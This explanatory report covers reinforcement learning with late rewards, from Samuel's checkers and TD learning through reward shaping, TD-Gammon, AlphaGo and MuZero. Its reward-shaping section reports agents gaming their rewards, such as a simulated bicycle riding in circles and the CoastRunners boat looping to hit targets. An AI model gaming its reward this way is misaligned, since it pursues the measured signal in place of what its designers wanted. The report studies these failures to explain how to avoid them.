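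Samuel's program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach, using a weighted sum of features such as how freely each side could move. The program assumed that each side would choose its best move, and passed the resulting score back to the current position. It then compared this score with the one it had saved for its previous position. If the later score was higher, the program shifted weight towards the features that had counted in its favour in the earlier position. If the later score was lower, the program did the reverse. Samuel wanted the score of a position to match the score of the positions that would probably follow.

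This is a TD error without the reward term. Samuel saw the danger that a program could make successive scores agree perfectly by using something irrelevant that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. He prevented this by fixing the weight of one feature, the difference in pieces between the two sides. The fixed weight kept the scores tied to the aim of winning, as the reward does in modern methods.

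Samuel also met the other difficulties described above. With two kings against one, every move still led to a win, so the version of his program that memorised positions had no way to pick out the moves that made progress. He solved this by shrinking a score slightly each time the program passed it back one move, which works like a discount factor below 1. In the version that adjusted weights, he found that the program gave credit to positions that allowed "spectacular moves" instead of the earlier positions that had prepared for them. He let the program compare scores over longer stretches of play, but acknowledged that this could push credit too far back.

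The weight-adjusting program played extremely poorly at first, but after 28 games it was described as "a better-than-average player". Samuel called its learning erratic, and a revised version learned more steadily.

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, calls Samuel's program the earliest and best-known use of a TD method. By then, several systems had used such methods successfully, but always as one part of a larger system, and nobody could explain why they worked. Sutton studied prediction on its own. His opening example is a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. The conventional approach waits until Saturday and corrects the whole week's forecasts. A TD method corrects Monday's forecast on Tuesday, using Tuesday's forecast.

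Sutton tested the methods on a random walk over seven positions in a row, labelled A to G from left to right. Each walk starts in the middle, at D, and moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches A or G. The task is to predict the probability of finishing at G. In this report's terms, reaching G gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, with γ = 1. The correct values for B to F are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6.

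He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and compared seven versions of TD(λ). The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much each TD error also changes the value estimates of states visited earlier. At λ = 0, each error changes only the latest state's estimate. At λ = 1, the method makes the same total adjustment as learning from the final outcome of each walk.

In the first experiment, Sutton presented each training set repeatedly until the predictions settled. The average error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest at λ = 1. The corrected graph in the *Erratum* plots the errors on a scale from 0.19 to 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.01, so the gap between the best and worst versions is at most about 0.06. Predicting 0.5 for all five states would give an error of about 0.24. Ten walks are therefore too few for any of these methods to predict accurately, and the experiment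 mainly shows which method makes better use of scarce data.

The second experiment tested a range of step sizes, with each method processing each training set only once and all predictions starting at 0.5. Learning from final outcomes again did worst, but the best setting was now near λ = 0.3. Sutton attributes this to TD(0) passing information back only one state per walk, as in the key-room trace. An intermediate λ immediately passes part of each error to earlier states as well. For example, in the first treasure episode, λ = 0.3 would raise the key room's estimate to 1.35 and Start's to about 0.36, while TD(0) would leave both at 0.

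The first result seems paradoxical because learning from final outcomes gives the smallest possible error on the training walks. Sutton and Barto explain it with eight short episodes involving two states. One episode starts in A, moves to B with a reward of 0, and ends with another 0. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. Since all eight episodes pass through B, its value should be 3/4. Learning from final outcomes gives A a value of 0, because the only episode from A earned nothing. TD(0) gives A the same value as B, 3/4, because A led to B with no reward along the way. The value of 0 fits A's only episode perfectly, but 3/4 is the better prediction if what happens in B does not depend on how the agent got there.

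The random walk favours TD because it has this property and is a very small task with a separate estimate for each state. Sutton and Barto say that TD methods have usually been faster in practice on tasks with random outcomes. But as of 2018, nobody had proved that either approach is faster in general.

### Learning without value estimates

Estimating value separately from reward is one way for an agent to learn actions that bring no immediate reward, but some methods learn such actions without estimating the value of any state along the way.

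Evolutionary search tries complete policies, keeps those with the highest total reward and makes random changes to them. The key-room example has only four policies, since the agent has two choices at Start, two in the key room and one at the door. Trying each policy once gives returns of 1, 1, 0 and 8.1, and the search keeps the last one, which reaches the treasure. This takes four episodes, compared with roughly 100 for Q-learning above. But the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of rooms. With 20 rooms and two actions in each, there are more than a million policies but only 40 action values. Evolutionary search also doesn't use information about what happened within each episode, so a successful policy gets credit for all its choices, including those in states it never visited.

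Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The Monte Carlo version, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm, learns from complete sampled outcomes. After an episode ends, it makes each action the agent took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. Suppose the agent starts with a 50% chance of going right and uses a step size of 0.1 with the usual formula for turning preferences into probabilities. One episode that reaches the treasure has a return of 8.1 from Start and raises the chance of going right to about 69%. An episode that ends with the snack has a return of 1 and raises the chance of going left only to about 52.5%. Over many episodes, the agent learns to favor going right without storing an estimate of the key room's value.

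These methods still evaluate behaviour by its return, not just by the next reward, and a policy's average return is by definition the value of its starting state. But they don't learn a value estimate for each later state. To learn an unrewarded step, an agent therefore has to be evaluated on long-term reward, but it doesn't need to store values.

Stored values can make learning more efficient. REINFORCE strengthens any action followed by a positive return, so it reinforces taking the snack even though a better option exists. Subtracting the estimated value of the state from the return corrects this. If the agent chooses at random both at Start and in the key room, Start has a value of 2.525, so the snack's return of 1 is below average and the update makes going left less likely. According to Sutton and Barto, this subtraction reduces the random variation in the updates without biasing them.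 Bootstrapping reduces the variation further but introduces bias, because the estimates may be wrong.

Value estimates also let an agent reuse what it has learned elsewhere. Suppose an agent has already estimated the key room's value at 9 and discovers a new corridor leading there. With a step size of 0.5, TD(0) gives the corridor an estimate of 4.05 as soon as the agent enters the key room. If the agent then leaves without collecting a reward, a method that learns from final outcomes records a return of 0 for the corridor. Sutton and Barto give a similar example of a commuter who moves to a new office but still joins the same highway. The commuter already knows how long the rest of the drive takes and has to learn only the new first part.

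Bootstrapping is not always faster. In the key-room trace, every episode had the same outcome, so there was no random variation to remove. A method that estimates values from complete returns, with the same step size of 0.5, would have raised the value of Start to 4.05 after the first episode. TD(0) needed five episodes to reach that value. Sutton notes that updating the states in reverse order would also remove the delay, but the agent would have to store the whole episode and wait until it ended. That is a serious problem in tasks that never end, or in which a poor policy can keep the agent from ever finishing.

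### How bootstrapping can spread errors

When an agent learns from its own estimates, an error in one can spread to others. Suppose the key room's estimate starts at 20 by accident, while the others start at 0. On the first trip, TD(0) raises Start's estimate to 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9, above its true value of 8.1, before the agent has received any reward. In this example the error fades because the reward from each trip to the treasure corrects the door's estimate, then the key room's and then Start's.

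Errors can last longer if the agent's description of the state leaves out something important. Sutton imagines a game position that a player knows to be bad because it has led to a loss 90% of the time. The player reaches it from a position never seen before, and then wins. Learning from the final outcome would rate the new position as a winning one. A TD method would rate it as bad because it led to a bad position, and this is usually the more sensible conclusion. But if the player always wins after reaching the bad position from the new one, the TD method would be wrong and learning from final outcomes would be right. The Markov property fails in this case because the outcome depends on how the player reached the bad position.

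Estimates can go further wrong when an agent has too many states to keep a separate estimate for each one. It then has to use a function, such as a neural network, in which changing one estimate also changes others. Suppose the estimate is w for the key room and 2w for the door, where w is a single adjustable number. The agent trains only on the move from the key room to the door, and never on opening the door. If w is 1, the target for the key room is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which gives a TD error of 0.8. A step size of 0.5 raises w to 1.4, but this also raises the door's estimate to 2.8, so the next target is even higher. After ten updates, w is about 29 and the door's estimate is about 58, although the only large reward in the task is 10.

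Including the move that opens the door would stop this growth, since its reward of 10 would pull the door's estimate back down. Off-policy training can leave such moves out, because the data may come from a different policy than the one the agent is learning about. Sutton and Barto warn that bootstrapping methods that use such functions may diverge under off-policy training, with estimates that grow without limit. Monte Carlo methods avoid this failure because their targets are actual returns, but they often learn more slowly.

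### Before the first reward

None of these methods can assign credit for a reward that the agent has never received. If all estimates start at 0 and every reward so far has been 0, every TD error is also 0. As Barto points out, neither the actor nor the critic learns anything until the agent happens to perform the right sequence of actions. REINFORCE has the same problem, because a return of 0 leaves its probabilities unchanged, and evolutionary search can't rank policies that all have a return of 0.

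The wait can be very long. Suppose the treasure lies behind 20 rooms with two actions each, and one wrong choice ends the episode. An agent that chooses at random reaches the treasure about once in a million episodes. After the first success, TD(0) passes the value back one room at a time, each time the agent enters a room whose estimate is already above zero. If the agent keeps choosing at random, the first room's estimate starts to rise only after about another million episodes on average, although a larger λ could pass some of the value back at once. Because of such delays, designers sometimes add reward for useful steps along the way, and some game-playing programs have failed at tasks with sparse reward.

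## Giving extra reward for useful steps

A designer who knows that the key matters can help the agent find its first treasure sooner by rewarding it for reaching the key room. Researchers call this reward shaping. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the task's own reward and F is the extra reward, but the designer still judges the resulting policy by R alone. People who train language models similarly choose whether to reward each step of a solution or only the final answer.

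Suppose entering the key room gives a reward of 2. With a step size of 0.5, the first visit raises Q-learning's estimate for going right from 0 to 1, which equals the snack's return, and the second raises it to 1.5. The agent now prefers to go right, even if it has never seen the treasure. The treasure route returns 2 + 8.1 = 10.1 and the snack still returns 1, so the best policy doesn't change.

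### When a bonus changes the best policy

Now suppose the agent can also walk back from the key room to Start, and that the key room pays 2 on every entry. An agent that walks back and forth forever enters the key room on its first, third and fifth moves, and so on, so its return is:

2 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.81² × 2 + … = 2/(1 − 0.81) = 10.53

This exceeds the 10.1 from going straight to the treasure, so the best policy is now to loop forever, which earns none of the task's own reward. Looping once and then fetching the treasure returns 2 + 0.81 × 10.1 = 10.18, which is better than going straight there but worse than looping forever.

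Looping gives the higher return whenever the bonus exceeds 10(1 − γ²), which is 1.9 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 a bonus of 0.2 is enough, because an agent that discounts less loses less by delaying the treasure and gains more from later loops.

Paying the bonus only once removes the loop, but it can still change the best policy, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out in discussing rewards written by language models. If the treasure were worth only 1, going right would be worth 0.81 and the snack would be the best choice. A single payment of 2 for reaching the key room would raise the value of going right to 2.81, making it the best choice instead.

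The best-known real case is an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained it to balance and ride to a goal at the same time. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). On each circle, it earned reward while riding towards the goal and then rode away without being punished.

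OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress towards the finish. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, their agent found an isolated lagoon and kept turning in a large circle, timing each lap to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

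DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That description fits the game less well than the bicycle, because the game's score was the agent's reward and nobody had added a bonus for targets to a separate reward for finishing. But the mistake is the same. Hitting targets is useful to someone who is racing along the course, and the agent could collect the reward for hitting them without racing.

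### Extra reward that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids these failures. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from s to s′:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Roughly speaking, the agent receives a payment for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays a charge for moving to a lower one. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is:

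[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. For a path of T moves, this leaves:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, the first term is 0. If the task never ends, that term shrinks to 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot affect it, since it depends only on where the path began. Writing V′ and Q′ for values in the shaped task, this gives, for every policy:

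V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s)

All the actions in a state lose the same amount of value, so their order and advantages stay the same, and so does the best policy. Klassen notes that because the equations hold for every policy, a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original one.

The slides also present a proof through the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the best action values, and then adding and subtracting γΦ(S′) on the right, gives:

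Q*(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q*(S′,a′) − Φ(S′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward. The equation is therefore the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and Q* − Φ is its solution. An action that maximises Q* also maximises Q* − Φ, because Φ(s) does not depend on the action.

In the key-room example, a potential of 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22 for the key room and 0 for every other state gives the same extra reward as before for entering the room, since 0.9 × 2.22 = 2. Leaving the room in any direction now gives an extra reward of −2.22. This comes one step later, so measured from Start it is discounted to 0.9 × −2.22 = −2. Each loop therefore adds 2 − 2 = 0. The return is 0 for looping forever, 1 for the snack and 8.1 for the treasure route, as in the task without extra reward.

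The extra reward for a single loop is not always zero. An agent that starts in the key room gets an extra reward of −2.22 for leaving and 2 for returning, for a discounted total of −2.22 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.42. If it repeats the loop forever, the discounted total is −2.22, the same as if it went straight to the door. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of the field, gives the weaker and more accurate result that individual moves in a loop may earn extra reward, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

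### The optimal value as a potential

The theorem allows any potential, including the optimal value itself. With Φ = V*, the shaped reward for a move is r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which gives:

| State | Action | Task reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left | 1 | 1 + 0 − 8.1 = −7.1 |
| Start | right | 0 | 0 + 8.1 − 8.1 = 0 |
| Key room | go on | 0 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Key room | leave | 0 | 0 + 0 − 9 = −9 |
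| Key room | walk back | 0 | 0 + 7.29 − 9 = −1.71 |
| Door | open | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

This reward is the TD error of a critic with the optimal values, so on average it equals the action's advantage under the best policy. Every move on the best route earns 0, and every other move earns a penalty equal to what the agent loses by making it. Even an agent that considers only the next reward now acts optimally, instead of always taking the snack.

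Reward and value are still different with this extra reward. The extra reward is a difference between two values, with the value of the state the agent leaves subtracted. A reward function that gave the agent V*(s) simply for being in s would leave out this subtraction. Reward functions learned from people's choices can have this fault. Marklund and colleagues give a counterexample to the suggestion that these learned functions are merely shaped and therefore fairly harmless.

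A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a guess. Ng and colleagues tested one on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent's moves succeed 80% of the time. They estimated each cell's value as minus its distance from the goal in moves, divided by 0.8. They also tried half that estimate. In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before reaching the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. This rewards progress through subgoals, as the key-room bonus does, but the agent cannot gain extra reward by going in circles.

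For some learning methods, shaping is equivalent to starting with better estimates. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives the extra reward with one that does not but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in s. Given the same experience, the two make the same updates. With Φ = V* and a step size of 0.5, for example, suppose both agents try the snack once:

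- With shaping, the estimate for going left moves from 0 to 0.5 × (−7.1) = −3.55.
- Without shaping, it moves from 8.1 to 8.1 + 0.5 × (1 − 8.1) = 4.55.

The two agents' estimates differ by 8.1 both before and after the update, and both agents now prefer to go right. The agents behave the same way whenever their choice of action depends only on differences between the estimates in a state. This is true of an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate, and of one that usually does so but occasionally explores at random. Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence to neural networks without further argument.

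### Conditions of the theorem

The potential must depend on the state, not the action, and the extra reward must use the same γ as the task. For tasks without discounting, the original theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state where no more reward is available.

The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) is the same for every policy only if all final states have the same potential, usually set to 0. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state with a potential of 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. Setting the potential of every ending to 0 solves the problem,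 because the agent then loses on the last move whatever extra reward it has gained. Leaving out the extra reward on the last move is not enough, because the states just before the endings can also have different potentials. If the optimal value is used as the potential, it is already 0 at every ending, because no reward follows a final state.

Ng and colleagues also proved, conversely, that any change to the rewards without the required form, other than multiplying them all by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular environment. The flat bonus of 2 did not have the required form, but it did no harm until the layout changed and gave the agent a way back to Start. A designer who does not know the layout cannot rule out that harm.

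The potential may change during training, according to a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that Bahrpeyma reviews. The extra reward must then be γ times the new potential of the state the agent enters, minus the potential that the state it leaves had when the agent was there. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma warns that stored experience can break the cancellation. If a program recomputes the later state's potential but keeps the earlier state's old one, the terms no longer match.

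### The same best policy, but different learning

The theorem covers only which policies are best, so an agent may still take longer to find one. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a poor potential can slow learning without limit because it can steer exploration away from useful states.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) measured such effects in small grid worlds. The agent has to cross a line of lava through a single gap to reach a goal in the opposite corner. It sees only a square of nearby cells. Reaching the goal gives a reward of up to 1, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with a reward of 0. The agent learns with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method with a critic.

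They tried two potentials, both equal to minus the distance to the goal as a share of the starting distance. One used the straight-line distance and the other the shortest path around the lava. A third scheme also used the straight-line distance, but it paid for progress and did not charge for moving away, like the bicycle's reward. With a view of seven cells by seven and ten runs of each kind, the results were:

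| Extra reward | Average final success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Straight-line progress, no charge | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning because it led the agent through the gap. The statistical evidence for a speedup over the unshaped agent was borderline here but clearer when the agent's view was five cells by five. The straight-line potential had no detectable effect on learning speed.

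The progress bonus without a penalty failed in all ten runs, and in ten more on an easier grid with a wall in place of the lava. Moving back and forth once between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to about 0.118. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever gives a return of up to about 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0, comparable to the return for reaching the goal.

The early deaths happen because final states have a potential of 0. All other states have negative potentials, so moving to any final state gives a positive extra reward. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives about +0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most +0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so entering the lava is never the best choice. But early in training, the agent has not yet learned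 what it loses by dying, and the extra reward for the last step is large.

Even a good distance measure does not always help. On the easier grid with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential failed to learn, while every unshaped run succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected a side effect of the formula, which gave the agent a slight bonus for standing still. They raised the potentials of all non-final states by 1, which turned this bonus into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and they did not determine the cause.

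### Rewards for means that help a limited learner

So far the aim has been to keep the best policy unchanged. But an agent with a short life may never find that policy, and a designer might get better results from a reward function with a different best policy. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) studies this possibility by distinguishing fitness, the designer's measure of how well the agent's whole life went, from reward, the signal the agent learns from. For a given agent and range of environments, it defines the optimal reward function as the one that leads to the highest expected fitness.

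The researchers' main test used a six-by-six grid divided by walls, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The positions of the food and water stayed fixed during a life of 75,000 steps but changed between lives. The agent learned by Q-learning, and the researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

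The best of them gave these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included such a penalty. The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much more of its life but produced low fitness.

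The thirst penalty treats an instrumental goal as a terminal one. With unlimited experience, the agent would not need the penalty, because Q-learning could work out from the reward for eating that water is valuable. The penalty gives the agent a signal before it has learned this. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), which used evolutionary search to find reward functions, likewise lists short lifetimes among the conditions where such a search should be most useful, along with environments that vary or change over time.

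Singh and colleagues also suggest which knowledge belongs in the reward function and which the agent should learn as value. Thirst prevents eating in every version of their grid, so a reward function can include a penalty for it from the start. The water's location differs between lives, so the agent has to learn which cells are valuable. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues later concluded that rewards for activities such as exploration and rewards for things such as food differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success.

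An arbitrary bonus can still be unsafe. The shaping theorem does not cover the thirst penalty, and the researchers found a good one by measuring the fitness that thousands of candidates produced. A designer who can observe only the agent's reward cannot make that comparison. In nature, reproduction selects among reward functions, and *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates this without scoring them centrally. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and learns from it during its own life. Agents that find more food live longer and have more offspring, which inherit their reward functions.

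## Game-playing programs with few or late rewards

Most board games give no reward until they end, and programs can learn them without added bonuses. Programs have become very strong at backgammon and Go with a reward only for the final result, by learning to predict that result from earlier positions. The same approach fails when the program never reaches a first reward, as happened for years in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

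### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a neural network from the early 1990s that learned backgammon by playing against itself. The only reward comes at the end of the game and depends on who won and whether the win was a "gammon", which counts double. For any position, the network estimates each side's chances of winning normally or with a gammon. Together these estimates give the expected number of points, which is the position's value with γ = 1.

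The network chooses moves for both sides, each time picking the move with the highest expected outcome for the player whose turn it is. It learns its estimates by TD(λ), and after the last move the actual result replaces the next estimate.

The first games were close to random and lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, while games between people last 50 to 60. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit the opponent's exposed checkers, protect its own and build blocking points. The rules give no reward for any of these, so the network could learn them only because they tend to lead to wins.

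The worth of such a feature depends on the rest of the board. Holding the "7 point" is useful early on, because it blocks the opponent and gives the player's other checkers a place to land, but it becomes a liability once those checkers are home. The network first learned a fixed worth for each feature and only later how the features depend on one another. A designer who gave a fixed bonus for holding the 7 point would have rewarded it even when it was a liability.

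After 200,000 games, a version of TD-Gammon that received only the raw board position matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program trained on expert games. Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features made the network much stronger. In 1991, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.1 later lost by a single point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. The later versions also searched a little way ahead, so better value estimates were not the only reason for the improvement.

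The estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than many of the differences between good and bad moves. But the moves available in one position lead to similar boards, so the errors in their estimates are similar and mostly cancel when the program compares the moves. Adding the same amount to every option leaves the ranking unchanged, as in potential-based shaping.

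TD-Gammon's wins against strong players do not show how much of its skill came from learning to predict outcomes. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a similar network without TD learning. The network still chose moves by scoring positions, but it was not trained to make those scores predict who would win. They repeatedly made a random change to a copy of the network, played the copy against the original, and moved the original's weights 5% of the way towards the copy's if the copy won enough games. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a benchmark program, and their best result was 45%.

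They concluded that TD learning had helped but "was not essential", and gave more credit to self-play and to backgammon itself. While the two sides can still hit each other's checkers, each side's chance of winning usually stays between about 15% and 85%. Almost every move can therefore affect the result, so the result carries some information about nearly all of them.

Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied with results for his own networks. A network of the same size won 55.7% of 10,000 games against Pubeval, and one with twice as many hidden units won 60.2%. He estimated that the difference between winning 40–45% and winning 56% of games amounts to 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. When he repeated the random-change experiment, his network won no more than 41%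 of games. Its weights stayed so small that it could represent only simple, additive judgements.

This comparison comes fairly close to isolating the contribution of value prediction, because both networks learned through self-play and had nearly the same structure. The test is imperfect because TD learning also corrects the network after every move, while the other method learns only from who won a handful of games.

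### AlphaGo's value network

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to defeat a professional Go player on a full-sized board when it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. Its reward is 0 on every move until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*).

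AlphaGo has separate networks for choosing moves and estimating values. The researchers first trained a policy network to imitate human players, then improved a copy of it through self-play with REINFORCE. The first round of self-play training used only the game results. Subtracting a value estimate from those results in a second round gave "a small performance boost". The resulting policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without searching ahead. Late rewards can thus improve a policy with little help from learned values, at least when the policy starts from human play.

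The value network predicts who will win if the improved policy network plays both sides from a given position. Unlike TD-Gammon, it learned directly from final results, without bootstrapping. The first attempt used complete human games and failed to generalise, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Consecutive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network had memorised games. The researchers then generated 30 million games and took one position from each, which brought the error to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

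During a game, AlphaGo searches through possible continuations and evaluates the positions where the search stops. Each evaluation is the average of the value network's prediction and the result of a rollout, in which a fast but weaker policy plays the game to the end. The search averages these evaluations for each move and mostly explores moves that look good or that it has rarely tried. AlphaGo then plays the move it explored most often.

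Silver and colleagues tested versions with parts of this evaluation removed:

| How the program evaluates positions | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Rollouts only | 2416 |
| Value network only | 2177 |
| Neither, and no search | 1517 |

The full version won 95% of its games against the version that used only rollouts. The 474-point rating gap between them measures what the value network added, but it understates the importance of value in general, because the average result of many rollouts is also an estimate of value, though for a weaker policy. The last version removes both estimates, but it also removes the search, so its low rating cannot be attributed to the missing estimates alone.

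The value network was weaker than rollouts when used alone, but combining them worked far better than either. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two complement each other because rollouts give exact results for games between weak players, while the value network gives approximate results for games between strong ones. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as rollouts with the strong policy network and took 15,000 times less computation.

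### MuZero's separate predictions of reward and value

AlphaGo knew the rules of Go, so it could work out where each move would lead and who had won. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which has to learn what its moves lead to. It turns the current observation into an internal state, then predicts how that state changes after each imagined move. At every imagined step it makes three predictions, each with its own training target:

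| Prediction | Training target |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward the game actually gave at that step |
| Value in board games | The final result |
| Value in Atari games | The next few rewards, plus the discounted value that the search estimated for the state after them |
| Policy | How often the search tried each move |

The search combines the first two predictions. For an imagined sequence of k moves, it adds up the predicted rewards and uses the predicted value v for everything afterwards:

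r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏvₖ

In the key-room example, a search two moves deep covers going right and then to the door. With correct value predictions, this route scores 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, while the snack scores 1. If the value prediction were always 0, the same search would score the treasure route at 0 and choose the snack. A search three moves deep would include the reward of 10 and find the treasure without any value prediction. The search needs value predictions to account for rewards beyond the point where it stops, and in Go the only reward usually lies beyond that point.

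Old data also affects the two predictions differently. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) trained a version of MuZero entirely on stored Atari games played by another agent. A stored reward remains a correct target for the reward prediction because it depends only on the state and the action. The value target includes the stored rewards from the next five steps, which are less reliable for this purpose because they also depend on how the other agent went on to play. The researchers used them anyway and found that the benefit of real rewards seemed to outweigh the bias.

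They also compared ways of choosing actions after training. The scores below are medians over 46 games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the agent that produced the data scores 100:

| How the program chooses actions | Policy trained to copy the data | Policy trained on search results |
|---|---|---|
| From the policy prediction | 54.0 | 203.2 |
| By highest value | 159.2 | 239.9 |
| By search | 169.7 | 265.3 |

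The left column gives the clearest evidence that the value estimates matter. Its policy only imitates the stored games, and choosing by value instead nearly triples the score. The gap is smaller in the right column, but that policy had already learned from searches that used the value predictions. Many Atari games also give points frequently, so these results are weaker evidence about tasks with a single late reward.

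Value estimates alone do not explain MuZero's strength. In the original paper, the researchers replaced its training with Q-learning and removed the search. This agent learned Ms. Pacman more slowly and ended with a much lower score, even though it still estimated action values. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) varied how MuZero uses search but kept its value estimates. Using a deeper search only to compute training targets for the policy gave a median of 68.5% of full MuZero's performance. Also using it to choose actions during training raised the median to 90.3%.

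Other experiments changed how the search uses value. The search can use an estimated value for a move it has not yet tried. *MiniZero* (2023) compared programs with and without this estimate. Leaving it out weakened play in 9×9 Go and four Atari games, but not in 8×8 Othello. The paper attributes the estimate's benefit to broader exploration when there are many possible actions, so the comparison does not directly test how accurate the values are.

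Inaccurate values can also make a larger search harmful. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that very large searches lowered scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, possibly because errors in the value estimates accumulated. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating policies unlike those it was trained on. The policy prediction reduces this problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

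### Montezuma's Revenge and the missing first reward

In backgammon, dice and mostly forward movement ensure that even randomly played games end, so TD-Gammon received a reward from its first game. Tesauro pointed out that in a game without chance, two untrained players might repeat the same moves forever, and a network would then learn nothing because it would "never receive the final reward signal".

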